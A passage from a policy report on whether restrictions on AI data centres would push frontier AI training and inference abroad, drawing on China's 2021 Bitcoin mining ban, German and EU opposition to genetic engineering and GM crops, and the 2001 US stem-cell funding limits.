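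The problem is worse in a small country. The 6,400-megawatt site in Texas would use about 56 terawatt-hours a year at full load, and all of Finland uses roughly 80. Finland can compete for several data centres like the 100-megawatt one in the model, but the largest American projects could not move there without being split up.

*If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?* (Barnes, 2026) suggests that technology companies may look to Latin America for "a more pliant environment" as American voters turn against them. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a letter of intent for a site of up to 500 megawatts in Argentina, but the letter does not commit anyone to build, and it predates the votes. Data centres can meet obstacles in Latin America too. In 2024 a Chilean court partly reversed Google's permit for a data centre in Santiago because of its likely effect on water supplies, and Google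 agreed to start again with a different cooling system.

Other hosts have also become more restrictive. Quebec has cheap hydroelectric power, but in 2024 its public utility in effect stopped supplying new large data centres. It has since proposed to charge those above five megawatts about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly double what other large industrial customers pay. Malaysia, which gained so much from Singapore's pause, has announced its own pause on data centres that don't serve AI, because of the strain on water and power.

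Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to share data centre construction with allies such as Canada, Australia and the Nordic countries. They think this would weaken the backlash, because the citizens of each country would feel they carried only part of the burden. On this view, some relocation is desirable, provided it goes to democracies. They oppose the Sanders moratorium because they expect it to favour authoritarian governments. The proposal is sensible, but it depends on Canadians objecting to data centres less than Ohioans do, and Quebec's utility has already had to ration electricity for them.

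### What can run far from its users

Training can happen far from any customer, although the chips in a cluster exchange data constantly and have to sit close together.

There is more disagreement about whether inference can move abroad. A common view in the industry is that it has to stay within about 50 milliseconds of the user, which would keep most of it in or near the country it serves. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that, at least for now, network delay is not a significant factor in most uses of AI. They seem to be right about the main uses. A signal crosses the Atlantic and returns in under a tenth of a second, while a chatbot often takes several seconds to write its answer. The delay will matter more for driverless cars, industrial robots and live translation. Many countries also require companies to process certain personal data at home, which ties some of the work to those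 countries.

If training is the easiest work to move, restrictions on building data centres would tend to push abroad the activity that safety regulators most want to supervise. Two things limit where training can go. Some countries' copyright laws may make it hard to train a frontier model there. Training also needs its power in one place, or in a few places close together, whereas a company can spread inference over many smaller sites. A country with 300 spare megawatts could serve millions of users but could not host the next frontier training run. The Carnegie model assumes that a data centre trains models while its chips are new and turns to inference as they age, so a site that a developer builds abroad for training will probably be serving customers a few years later.

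### Where frontier developers have their compute

A May 2025 estimate put about three-quarters of the world's AI clusters in the United States, and much of what frontier developers have opened since is there too. Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had nearly 500 megawatts running within 18 months. It appears to hold more computing power than all of Europe's publicly reported large AI data centres combined. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, opened its first phase after 13 months. It was running about 100,000 Nvidia chips by December 2025, and the developer plans to reach 1.2 gigawatts there. When OpenAI needed more power than its existing sites could supply, it searched from Wisconsin to Michigan, The Information reported.

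Plans for the next few years follow the same pattern. Besides the Texas site for Anthropic, developers are planning a 5-gigawatt site in Louisiana, according to an analyst Korolov interviewed. Abroad, the first phase of Stargate UAE should bring 1.4 gigawatts by January 2028. OpenAI and its partners have announced 230 megawatts in Norway, and the investment firm Brookfield plans a 750-megawatt campus in Sweden. A 720-megawatt site in Northumberland, in northern England, is due to start operating in 2030 and to be finished in 2036. These four foreign plans and Humain's 2030 target total 5 gigawatts, less than the Texas site alone.

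If American states refused data centres, developers could expand these foreign sites, and for a few gigawatts they probably would. They could not quickly move the tens of gigawatts that a national halt would stop. Johor could take some of it, but much of its existing capacity already serves other customers, including ByteDance. In the first few years, a national halt would therefore mostly delay or cancel projects, and the amount that moved abroad would be limited by how fast Norway, the Gulf and Malaysia could supply electricity.

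## Where Bitcoin mining went after China banned it

No country has yet halted AI data centres nationwide, so nobody can observe how much of the work would go abroad. The closest precedent is China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining, another electricity-intensive kind of computing. China then had a larger share of Bitcoin mining than any other country, though a smaller share than the United States now has of AI computing.

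### Why mining moves so easily

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. Miners run computers that compete to guess a number, and about every ten minutes one of them guesses right, adds a block of transactions to the public record and earns new bitcoins and fees. The machines do nothing else, need little internet capacity and serve no customers, so they can run almost anywhere with cheap electricity. *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (de Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues, 2022) describes how many Chinese miners used to move with the seasons, going to Sichuan and Yunnan for hydropower in the wet season and then returning to coal-dependent provinces such as Xinjiang.

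The way Bitcoin pays miners also tends to undo a national ban. The software issued 6.25 new bitcoins per block in 2021, however many machines were running, and it adjusts the difficulty of the guessing to keep blocks ten minutes apart. If R is the total reward, h one miner's computing power and H everyone's, then

expected income = R × h / H

Just before the ban, China had 44% of Bitcoin's computing power. If miners with that share stop, the total falls to 56% of its old level, and every remaining miner earns about 1.8 times as much for the same electricity. The higher earnings attract new machines until one more would barely cover its costs. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) therefore predicts that computing power will recover after a ban unless the ban permanently changes bitcoin's price, although a shortage of machines can delay the recovery.

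### From 44% to zero and back

The main record of the ban is a monthly map of mining by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. China's share was already falling, from 75.53% in September 2019 to about 44% in May 2021. Inner Mongolia banned mining in March 2021 on environmental grounds, and other provinces followed in May and June. The map shows China's share as zero in July and August.

The whole network's computing power, known as its hashrate, also fell. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) put the drop in June at 38%, and de Vries and colleagues found that the hashrate at the start of July was 45% below its May level. Miners measure hashrate in exahashes per second (EH/s), or quintillions of guesses per second. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the network reached a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June and was back to 194 EH/s, almost its level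 before the ban, by 21 December.

The United States gained the most, with its share of global mining rising from 16.8% in April to 35.4% in August, while Kazakhstan's rose from 8.2% to 18.1%. These shares rose partly because China's disappeared, but American mining also grew in absolute terms, from 26 EH/s in June to 43 in August and 71 in January 2022.

In September China reappeared in the data with 22.29% of Bitcoin's computing power, second only to the United States, although the ban was still in force.

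### How researchers locate miners

Most miners join pools, which combine many people's machines, share out the rewards and can see each member's internet address. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that three or four pools, with 32% to 38% of the network between them, report their totals by country, and that the researchers extrapolate to everyone else. This method works only if addresses reveal where machines are and these pools' members resemble other miners. The sample relied heavily on pools that used to be headquartered in China, so it may have overstated China's share.

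Miners can also disguise their IP addresses. The map showed more than 9% of the network in Germany and Ireland in August 2021, though the Cambridge researchers knew of no meaningful mining in either country. They also doubted that anyone could have found or built enough hidden sites to raise China's share from zero to 22% in a month. More likely, many miners had kept operating in China that summer while appearing to be abroad.

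Researchers can estimate the total hashrate without knowing where miners are, so it provides a check on China's reported share. The total fell by about as much as that share did, so most Chinese miners probably did switch off in June. It then regained 20% in July and August. Rauchs took this as a sign that owners had redeployed some Chinese machines overseas, though some of the recovery may have come from machines secretly restarting in China.

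The most recent estimate, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), gives China 12.2% of the network, behind the United States with 36.7% and Russia with 17.2%. China's 115 EH/s is more than it had before the ban, mainly because today's machines make far more guesses per second. The estimate draws on pool data, trade in machines and the software they run, so it isn't strictly comparable with Cambridge's map. Surveys are worse at finding secret miners because people who mine illegally rarely answer them. The United States had 75.4% of reported activity in the University of Cambridge's 2025 survey of 49 mining firms, but American firms were overrepresented.

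### How much of it leaked

De Vries and colleagues put the network at about 160 EH/s in May 2021, and the later totals below follow from Cambridge's figures.

| EH/s | Whole network | China | Everywhere else | Gain elsewhere since May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 160 | 70 | 90 | – |
| August 2021 | 121 | 0 reported | 121 | 31 |
| January 2022 | 188 | 40 | 148 | 58 |

If China's ban blocked 70 EH/s, the leakage rate, or the share that reappeared abroad, was 44% by August and 83% by January. Both figures are too high, because the August gain includes Chinese miners who were hiding behind foreign addresses and the January gain includes growth that would have happened anyway. The United States alone had been adding about 2 EH/s a month before the ban, and eight months of that would account for about 17 of the 58 EH/s gained abroad by January. Subtracting it leaves 41 EH/s, or 59% of what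 China officially stopped.

About 40 EH/s was running in China in January 2022, so the ban had lastingly removed only about 30 of the original 70 EH/s. Mining abroad grew by 58 EH/s. Bitcoin's price also more than doubled between July and November 2021, which would have attracted new machines even without a ban. But unrelated growth would have to explain about three-quarters of the 58 EH/s for less than half of the lost 30 to have moved abroad. Most likely, nearly all the mining that China lastingly stopped reappeared elsewhere within eight months, but this was less than half of what China had.

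### Dirtier electricity

Beijing had several motives for the ban. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) notes that the government was tightening its control of electronic payments at the same time. Moving the miners out helped with that and freed electricity in China. It did not help the climate, because carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever miners emit it.

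De Vries and colleagues matched Cambridge's map to each country's electricity supply and estimated that the renewable share of Bitcoin's electricity fell from an average of 41.6% in 2020 to 25.1% in August 2021, largely because miners lost Chinese hydropower. The carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour rose by 17%, from 478 to 558 grams. Coal's share of the mix fell from 39% to 30%, but de Vries told Fortune (2022) that Kazakh coal was 50% more carbon-intensive than Chinese coal. At August's rate of power use, Bitcoin would emit about 65 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, compared with about 56 million if the same electricity had come from the 2020 mix.

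The 17% is probably an upper estimate of the lasting effect, because it compares a single month, when the map showed no mining in China, with a full year. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's own model shows a rise of only 3% between 2020 and 2021 as a whole, though half of 2021 came before the ban. De Vries and colleagues note that the 17% could also be too low, since the rise would be 20% if the miners who appeared to be in Germany and Ireland were spread across the other countries. Neither model shows that the ban made mining cleaner.

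The electricity mix may have become greener since then. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) previews a second Cambridge survey, but the figures are preliminary and come from companies willing to disclose their data.

### Kazakhstan changes its mind

Kazakhstan had industrial Bitcoin mines by 2017, and after China's ban its miners were flooded with calls from Chinese owners who wanted space for their machines, which crossed the border by the truckload. The country's hashrate, the computing power used for mining, peaked at 27 EH/s in October 2021, when the grid was close to its limits. Repeated power cuts followed. In January 2022 the authorities shut down the internet for a week during deadly protests, and the worldwide hashrate immediately fell by 15%.

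Kazakhstan's government raised taxes on miners and began to pursue unregistered ones. Later it rationed miners' electricity and required them to sell coins through the financial centre in Astana. By the middle of 2026 the country had about 15 EH/s, or 1.6% of a network that had grown fivefold since the exodus, and it was no longer in Philpot's top ten. The government has since signed a decree with tax exemptions for miners, so its policy may be changing again.

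Kazakhstan welcomed Bitcoin miners until they strained its grid, which took less than a year. Malaysia's welcome to data centres followed a similar course. A country with lax rules may therefore not keep them for the life of a data centre, though it can also reverse restrictions it has imposed.

### New York's narrower ban

New York restricted mining much less than China did. In November 2022 Governor Hochul, who would later pause permits for large data centres, signed a two-year moratorium on new air permits for fossil-fuelled power plants that supply Bitcoin mines on site. Companies had begun reopening uneconomic plants to power mines, and environmentalists warned that 30 more might reopen. The moratorium did not apply to pending applications or to miners who bought power from the grid.

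At the end of 2021, New York had 9.77% of American Bitcoin mining, or just under 4% of the world's. Miners who wanted a cheap fossil-fuelled site could go to Pennsylvania, which subsidised a company that burned waste coal, or to Kentucky, which offered tax breaks. They could therefore easily choose another state, but nobody can calculate what share of the blocked mining moved within the country, because the law mostly stopped projects that companies had not yet proposed. Although the law could keep old plants in New York closed, it could not lower the Bitcoin network's emissions if the same machines ran on coal in Kentucky.

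### How far the comparison with AI holds

Bitcoin mining moved abroad for reasons that mostly don't apply to frontier AI. China ordered working mines to close, so their owners could no longer legally use their machines at home. Many sold them or shipped them abroad, and trade in second-hand machines boomed on Kazakh Telegram channels. American moratoriums mostly spare existing data centres, so companies could place their next chip orders abroad rather than move the chips they already use.

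Those chips are also much harder to get than mining machines. *SoK* (2022), a survey of how decentralised cryptocurrencies are, notes that the four main manufacturers of mining machines are all based in China. China thus banned mining while its companies kept selling the machines abroad, and a buyer in Kazakhstan needed no licence. The United States, by contrast, controls exports of AI chips. If China had also banned exports of mining machines, the network would surely have recovered more slowly.

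The other large difference is power, mainly how much each site needs. In May 2021 the whole Bitcoin network drew about 13 gigawatts. China's 44% would have been about 5.7 gigawatts, a little less than one 6.4-gigawatt site under construction in Texas. Miners could divide that load among many small sites and use whatever spare power a country had. The largest mining campus in South America has 240 megawatts of capacity (Cecere and Farahani, *Inside South America's Biggest Bitcoin Mining Facility*). A frontier training run needs several times as much in one place. AI sites also need more elaborate cooling, because the newest AI racks produce too much heat for the fans that cool many mines.

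Miners can tolerate poor electricity supplies because they have no customers. When Kazakhstan's miners went offline, miners elsewhere earned more. *The Last Cheap Watt* (2026) contrasts this with AI data centres, which have signed contracts and must stay running. A developer could perhaps pause training when an unreliable grid failed, but leaving its chips idle would be very expensive. Staffing matters less than one might expect, because mines and AI data centres both need electricians and technicians, and the scarce researchers who design a training run can do it from another country.

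Secrecy helped miners stay in China. They scattered small operations and used off-grid electricity, and mining pools could see only their internet addresses. A gigawatt data centre is visible from the air and needs a grid connection or a row of turbines, so a government could hardly overlook frontier training on its territory. Inference with an open-weight model on a few hundred chips would be much harder to find.

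Bitcoin's fixed reward may be the most important difference between mining and AI, because it guarantees that someone will profit from replacing a miner who stops. AI has no equivalent, since customers would buy less computing if a halt made it more expensive. A leakage rate near 100% is therefore a poor forecast for AI data centres, especially in the first few years.

Power connections may be easier to reuse than mining machines are to move. Philpot reports that publicly listed miners have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing, and that sites keep their land and power when they switch to this work. Some American mines that grew after China's ban are becoming AI sites. The same could happen on a smaller scale in Paraguay, Oman and the United Arab Emirates, which all have substantial mines.

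Miners who left China went wherever they could plug in soonest, and for many that meant Kazakhstan, which had old coal plants and a weak grid. They did not choose it for how well it would control the harm from mining. If a halt in America pushed even a small part of frontier AI training abroad, developers in a hurry would also look first for spare power and accept whatever safety rules the host country had.

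## How opposition to genetic engineering changed where European firms worked

Several German drug companies moved genetic engineering abroad in the 1980s, although no law required them to stop. They faced protests, lawsuits and officials who granted permits and then withdrew them, and their managers concluded that the work would be easier in another country. The pauses in New York and Texas also left developers unsure which projects the state would eventually approve, so the German companies' experience may be a better guide to frontier AI than that of Bitcoin miners, who left China because the government ordered them to close.

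Genetic engineering, also called recombinant DNA technology, means moving genes from one organism to another. For example, if scientists put the human insulin gene into bacteria, the bacteria make human insulin, and a company can grow them in tanks.

### What protest did inside six drug companies

Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009), in *From Streets to Suites*, traced how the German opposition affected six companies between 1980 and 1990: Bayer, BASF, Hoechst, Schering, Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim. These companies made up about 80% of Germany's research-intensive drug industry. The researchers collected 295 newspaper articles and nine hours of television footage, and interviewed 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists who had taken part in the main events. They stopped at 1990 because a federal law on biotechnology plants took effect the following year. Earlier changes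 could not have been made to comply with that law, though some companies may have been anticipating it.

In the early 1980s, German companies and researchers applied for more biotechnology patents per head than their American counterparts. But Germany had no venture capital and no biotechnology start-ups, so if the big companies hesitated, nobody else would take over.

The opposition grew out of the environmental movement. West Germany's Green Party entered the federal parliament in 1983, and activists warned that engineered bacteria, if they escaped, could do damage as irreversible as that from a nuclear accident. The comparison became more persuasive after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Women's groups attacked genetic counselling as a continuation of Nazi eugenics. Near several planned plants, campaigners gave residents ready-made objection forms to sign and file.

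None of this persuaded the executives. Protesters did not disrupt the companies' operations or win over their main shareholders. Germans accepted genetically engineered drugs from abroad while opposing factories for them at home. Labour leaders on the companies' works councils saw the activists as a threat to employment, whereas a backlash against AI job losses would aim to protect it.

Protest affected the companies partly by embarrassing the people who would normally have argued for the technology. One former head of research told Weber and colleagues that his company had built a laboratory in the United States and sent Germans to work there, but they came home unwilling to do biotechnology in Germany. Some scientists did not tell their children what they worked on, because teachers would criticise it. Executives in other divisions, such as chemicals, wanted the same investment money and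 could now cite public fears as a reason not to spend it on biotechnology.

Protest also made investments harder to value. Approval for a biotechnology plant took a few months for Boehringer Mannheim in Bavaria, a year or two for BASF in Ludwigshafen, and four years or more for Hoechst in Frankfurt. One executive's rule of thumb was that overspending by half on a new drug's development lowers its total return by 10%, overspending by half on production lowers it by 15%, and launching a year late lowers it by 30%, partly because a rival may get the patent first. In the Carnegie model, a year's delay lowers a data centre's value by only 5.5%, so drug companies had much more reason to avoid a slow regulator than data centre builders do.

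### Why Hoechst and Bayer fell behind

Hoechst, Bayer and both Boehringer companies all entered biotechnology early, but only the Boehringer companies succeeded in it. Weber and colleagues judged success by product launches up to 2000 and by the ratings of industry experts. They explain the difference mainly by what else a company made and who sat on its board.

| Company | Board members with a medical, drug or biochemical background, 1985–89 | Local opposition | Success with biotechnology products |
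|---|---|---|---|
| Bayer | 9% | strong | low |
| Hoechst | 17% | strong | low |
| BASF | 8% | moderate | low |
| Schering | 32% | strong | high, after 1990 |
| Boehringer Mannheim | 49% | weak | high |
| Boehringer Ingelheim | 65% | weak | high |

Bayer, Hoechst and BASF made chemicals as well as drugs, so their boards compared a biotechnology project with a new chemical product that might earn money within two or three years. The protests made biotechnology look worse in that comparison. The Boehringer companies concentrated on drugs, and their executives believed they had to master biotechnology to survive. They therefore compared a German project only with other biotechnology projects, whose returns were just as uncertain. Bayer and Hoechst held more biotechnology patents than most comparable companies, so lack of knowledge does not explain the failures.

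The causes are hard to separate with only six companies. The Boehringer companies were the most specialised, but they also worked in places with few activists and faced the least opposition. Schering is the most useful case because it changed while its surroundings did not. It was based in Berlin, a centre of the protests, and in the late 1980s it mostly avoided commercial biotechnology. New managers took over in 1989 and began selling its chemical businesses. In 1990 they bought two American biotechnology companies, and Schering launched successful products later in the decade. This suggests that a specialised company will pursue a contested technology even where the public is hostile, but Schering did so partly by going abroad.

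Opposition to genetic engineering also moved some work within Germany. When Schering wanted to start making its drug Betaseron in 1995, it hired Boehringer Ingelheim's existing plant in Baden-Württemberg instead of building one in Berlin, partly because Berlin's government often changed hands.

OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the specialised drug companies, since they sell little besides AI. Opposition would probably not make them give up frontier AI, but it might well change where they work. Large cloud companies have other businesses to invest in, but by 2026 most of them probably regarded AI as essential too.

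### Hoechst's insulin plant

Hoechst, an important insulin maker, had expected to produce genetically engineered insulin at full scale by the mid-1980s. In 1985 the Greens joined a coalition government for the first time, in Hesse, the state where Hoechst planned its plant. Their leader, Joschka Fischer, became environment minister, and his ministry revoked and blocked the permits Hoechst needed for its biotechnology plants. A later government restored the permits.

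Permits could still be withdrawn. In *Biotech Plant Draws Fire In Germany*, Williams described Hoechst's $40 million project to make insulin in three stages. The company would first produce a mass of biological material, then extract proinsulin, the substance from which insulin is made, and finally convert the proinsulin into insulin. In the late 1980s the state approved the second stage. Several hundred citizens protested, and officials reversed the decision so that they could study a 20-page document from an environmental group. Hoechst's chairman, Wolfgang Hilger, called the setback "terrifying" and "ridiculous".

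In November 1989 a group of citizens won a case against Hoechst before an administrative court in Hesse, as the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked* reported. The judges ordered construction to stop at once and ruled that nobody could build or run a plant that used gene technology until parliament specifically allowed it. So having no law was as bad for Hoechst as a ban, and arguably worse, because the company had no standard it could meet to get the plant approved.

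Germany's Genetic Engineering Act of 1990 supplied the missing law, regulating biotechnology plants but permitting many practices that activists wanted to end. Many activists felt they had failed, and the movement's attention soon shifted from medicine to genetically modified food. Some companies were also unhappy with the Act. A BASF executive complained that it severely restricted research and development, and German parties were soon discussing how to simplify it.

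The Act came too late for Hoechst, whose board had decided in 1988, a year before the court ruling, to make future biotechnology investments outside Germany. The company invested in its subsidiary Roussel-Uclaf in France and Belgium, while the Frankfurt plant remained a little-used "demonstration facility" until at least the mid-1990s. Hoechst later merged its drug business into a new company, Aventis, with its head office in Strasbourg.

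### Where the work went

Bayer faced delays to a plant in Wuppertal that was to make a protein for people with haemophilia, and in 1988 it set up production in Berkeley, California. Between them, Bayer and Hoechst shifted production to Japan, the United States and France.

BASF moved research abroad by putting a new biotechnology centre in the United States. Leff reported in the trade newsletter BioWorld that Peter Moesta, who ran the venture, said "the nasty situation" in German public opinion had pushed it out of the country. The company first thought of Strasbourg and considered the Netherlands and Japan before it turned to the United States. Moesta was first drawn to California, but it was ten or eleven hours from the head office, both by plane and for scheduling phone calls, so the company decided on the East Coast in the autumn of 1988. It then ranked six criteria: regulation, science,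 qualified staff, access to Frankfurt airport, lifestyle and the general business climate.

BASF chose a biotechnology park in Worcester, Massachusetts, 40 miles west of Cambridge. The park already had its permits, so the company did not need an environmental review. BASF signed the purchase contract in February 1989 and expected to spend $84 million on construction and start with 230 employees. It signed nine months before the court stopped Hoechst's plant and more than a year before the Genetic Engineering Act, so neither the ruling nor the act can have caused the move.

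But America was also BASF's second-largest market, and the company had factories there but no research. It might eventually have opened an American laboratory even if Germans had welcomed biotechnology, in which case part of the Worcester centre would not count as relocation.

Moving abroad also created problems. Bayer spread research, development, production and marketing across several American units that were each responsible for their own profits and had little experience of working together. Weber and colleagues found that Bayer's and Hoechst's main drug units in Germany cited patents from other parts of their own companies much less often than comparable units of American firms did. Weber told Kellogg Insight's *The Fall of German Biotech* (2011) that the companies "didn't foresee or anticipate all the consequences". An AI developer that moved only its data centres would mostly avoid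 these problems.

German biotechnology recovered, but most of the work that had left did not return. Both Boehringer companies and Schering launched products in the 1990s, and start-ups began to appear after 1995 with help from venture capital and the government's BioRegio programme. Bayer's chief executive called it "illusory" to expect that legislation in 1992 would bring his company's biotechnology research back. A country that drives an industry away and later welcomes it back may therefore have to grow new companies instead of recovering the old ones.

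### Crops that Europe would not grow

Opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops lasted much longer, and clearer laws did less to change it. The EU authorised hardly any new GM products after October 1998. In June 1999 several environment ministers agreed to suspend approvals until stricter rules on labelling and traceability were in place, creating an unofficial moratorium.

Companies cut their field trials almost immediately. Developers must test a GM crop outdoors before seeking approval to sell it, and in Europe they must notify a national authority before a trial. *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) counted 1,687 notifications between 1991 and 2001, with the annual number falling by 76% after 1998. A Nature Biotechnology report, reposted by GMWatch as *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, reported a fall from 254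 to 61 and expected only 33 in 2002, while the United States received 900 to 1,100 a year.

The two systems count trials differently, since an American notification covers one year and a European one covered 2.6 years on average. If there were about 1,000 American trials in both 1998 and 2001, the number in Europe fell from roughly two-thirds of the American number to a sixth.

The European Commission's *Life Sciences and Biotechnology* (2003) reports that 39% of the companies and institutes that responded to a survey had cancelled GM research projects in the previous four years. The share was 61% in the private sector and 23% in the public sector. CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* reports that about 22% gave legal uncertainty as their main reason. Others cited public dislike of GM products or doubts about whether anyone would buy them.

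The survey counted cancelled projects but not relocated ones. Lheureux and Menrad expected large companies to "continue relocating" their research outside the EU, but they did not count how many had already done so. Allmark (2025), in a student thesis, attributed the fall in trials to strict regulation and concluded that private research had moved to more lenient countries. A decline in Europe while activity held steady in America is weak evidence of relocation, because the same pattern would appear if companies stopped developing crops for European farmers. Allmark's figures do show how far the markets had diverged, with GM varieties covering 93% of the American maize area and 96% of the soybean area, but under 1% of the EU's maize area and none of its soybean area.

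Field trials kept declining after the EU changed its rules. A revised directive entered into force in 2001, and the survey's researchers expected a surge in trials once labelling rules followed. Instead, *New EU rules fail to halt fall in GM research* (2004), an article reposted by GMWatch, reported that notifications had kept falling steeply in most member states. More than two decades later, Testbiotech's *Field trials of NGT plants* (2026) still found very few new applications to test conventional GM crops. Testbiotech is a critic of the technology, but it agrees with the industry's supporters about the decline. Companies had a procedure to follow under the directive, but they still lacked customers and governments willing to vote for approvals.

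### BASF moves its head office

In January 2012, BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant-science business from Limburgerhof in Germany to North Carolina and stop developing products meant only for European fields. These included several potato varieties and a wheat that resisted fungal disease. The company's press release, reproduced in GMWatch's *BASF moves GM division out of Europe* (2012), said it made no sense to keep investing in these products when most European consumers, farmers and politicians rejected genetic engineering.

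BASF spent 13 years getting EU approval for Amflora, a potato that made starch for industry, and German opposition was so strong that test sites needed constant guards, according to Deutsche Welle's *Giving in?* (2012).

BASF's move was smaller than the headlines suggested. Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations from Europe* reported that BASF would move its biotechnology research to the United States but was expanding its research sites in Ghent and Berlin, because both cities had excellent universities and institutes, even though conditions for growing GM crops in Europe were poor. North Carolina was not a new location either, as the plant-science business had worked there since 1998, according to BASF (2012).

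According to its press release, BASF planned to cut 78 positions and transfer 123 others from two German sites, leaving it with 140 fewer positions in Europe. About 62 of the transfers must therefore have been to places outside Europe and about 61 to other European sites. As a rough measure of leakage, 39% of the roughly 200 affected jobs would disappear, 31% would leave Europe and 30% would move within it. The products designed for European farmers did not move, because there was no demand for them outside Europe.

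A year later BASF also gave up seeking European approval for three of its potatoes. BASF (2013) blamed regulatory uncertainty and threats to destroy its fields. The same announcement ended a project on more nutritious maize and closed six American field sites, so not every cut was a response to politics. BASF (2016) announced that it would cut about half of its 700 plant-biotechnology research jobs, including 180 in Europe and 140 in North America. By then American farmers had bought GM crops for two decades, but BASF still found many of its projects too difficult or expensive.

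### What Europe went on importing

Europeans continued to use GM crops grown abroad. Their livestock eat large amounts of imported soya, much of it from GM varieties in Brazil, Argentina and the United States. Lheureux and Menrad had predicted that, without European field trials, many applications for approval would cover only import and processing. Europe's restrictions kept the crops out of its own fields but gave it little influence over how Brazilian farmers grew them. An American state that refused data centres but kept using AI would be in much the same position.

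The EU has since relaxed its rules for some newer techniques, such as gene editing, which changes a plant's DNA at a chosen point and often adds no gene from another species. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes the regulation that the EU adopted on 17 June. A plant with only a few changes, of a kind that conventional breeding could have produced, will be exempt from most GM rules unless developers have made it tolerate herbicides or produce an insecticide. Breeders must still label its seed. Plants with more extensive changes will need a full risk assessment and approval, and member states may ban their cultivation.

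The regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission, and the old rules remain in place until then. The regulation does not cover gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms, according to Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti's *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*.

It could still attract some research. Testbiotech counts about 100 field trials of gene-edited plants since 2016 in Europe, including Britain, which has already relaxed its rules. None of the EU's approved trials is running in Germany, according to *Focus on contamination risks*, published by VLOG, an association of producers of GM-free food. Companies outside the EU have already developed gene-edited crops, such as low-gluten wheat and disease-resistant potatoes, and the new rules will also cover imports of these.

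### Cambridge's pause

Cambridge, Massachusetts, also stopped some genetic engineering for a time, but it ended up with one of the world's largest biotechnology industries. In July 1976, after Harvard planned a laboratory for some of the riskier recombinant DNA experiments, the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on such work, which it later extended. It asked a board of residents to study the risks. The board recommended allowing the research under federal safety guidelines plus some local safeguards, and the council passed an ordinance along those lines in February 1977. In 1981 it applied the rules to private companies as well, and Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened in the city soon afterwards.

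Leff counted 142 biotechnology start-ups in greater Boston in the early 1990s, when BASF's centre was nearing completion. Only the San Francisco Bay Area had more. BASF had ranked regulation as its top concern, yet it chose a site less than an hour's drive from a city that regulated genetic engineering by ordinance. That fits the idea that companies can accept regulation if they know what the rules are.

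But Cambridge had so many other advantages that the ordinance may have mattered little. It had Harvard and MIT, and America had venture capital when Germany had none. The Bay Area did even better without Cambridge's ordinance. The pause also affected only a few university experiments for about seven months, when there was hardly any biotechnology industry to drive away. By contrast, Hoechst already had a large investment under way when Hesse began to reverse its permits, and the company's trouble lasted most of a decade.

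### Whether clear rules keep companies

Doubt about the rules can drive a company out even when the rules themselves would not. The earlier comparison set a project's value v, less the cost c of complying, against v less the cost m of moving, and it assumed that the developer knew what it would have to do. If p is the chance that the authorities let the project go ahead, and the project is worth nothing if they don't, then

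stay = p × (v − c)  
move = v − m

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory is worth 100, complying with the rules at home costs 10, and building abroad avoids those rules but costs an extra 15. If approval is certain, the company stays, because 90 is more than 85. If there is a one in ten chance that a court or a new minister stops the project, staying is worth only 81 on average, and the company leaves, even though it would have accepted a known rule that cost up to 15. The example leaves out money already spent on a cancelled factory, which would make staying look worse.

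The comparison between German regions supports this better than Cambridge does, because companies in Bavaria and Hesse had the same federal law and similar access to capital. Boehringer Mannheim got its approval within months in Bavaria, which had a stable, business-friendly government, while Hoechst waited for years in Hesse, where elections could reverse a permit. Bavaria had no clearer statute than Hesse before 1990, so companies there must have relied on the politics being predictable. The court stopped Hoechst's plant because there was no federal law on genetic engineering, so a good one in the early 1980s might have given the company similar confidence.

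Clear rules help less when they are harsh or when there are few customers. China's ban on Bitcoin mining was clear, yet it drove out much of the industry. The EU's revised directive gave crop developers a defined procedure, but few farmers or shoppers wanted the product, so v was small and no procedure could have made the investment worthwhile. Frontier AI is closer to insulin than to Amflora in this respect, because demand for it is strong in the places resisting it. Developers there would probably accept a demanding rule if they could rely on it.

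Few of the American measures of 2026 offer that. New York's pause, the halt in Sanders's bill and the moratorium Hinojosa has promised Texans have no end date. Maine's vetoed bill came closest to what Cambridge did because it combined a temporary halt with a local study.

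## Whether researchers move: stem cells and AI

Washington could probably stop a frontier company from leaving the country but not stop its researchers from leaving, so it matters whether restrictions would drive researchers out. American biologists faced a similar situation in 2001, when President George W. Bush limited federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells. Several researchers have measured what happened next.

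### What the 2001 rule withheld

Embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old and can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them from human embryos in 1998, and biologists hoped they would eventually help patients with Parkinson's disease or diabetes. Extracting the cells normally destroys the embryo, which many Americans consider wrong. Since the mid-1990s, Congress had refused to fund research that destroys embryos, so the biotechnology company Geron paid for Thomson's work.

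In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of academic biomedical research in the United States, offered to support work on cells that others had extracted with private money. It scheduled a meeting for the following April to review the first applications, but cancelled it a few days beforehand so that the new Bush administration could reconsider the policy. On 9 August 2001 Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory. It could not pay for creating new lines or for studying any created after his speech.

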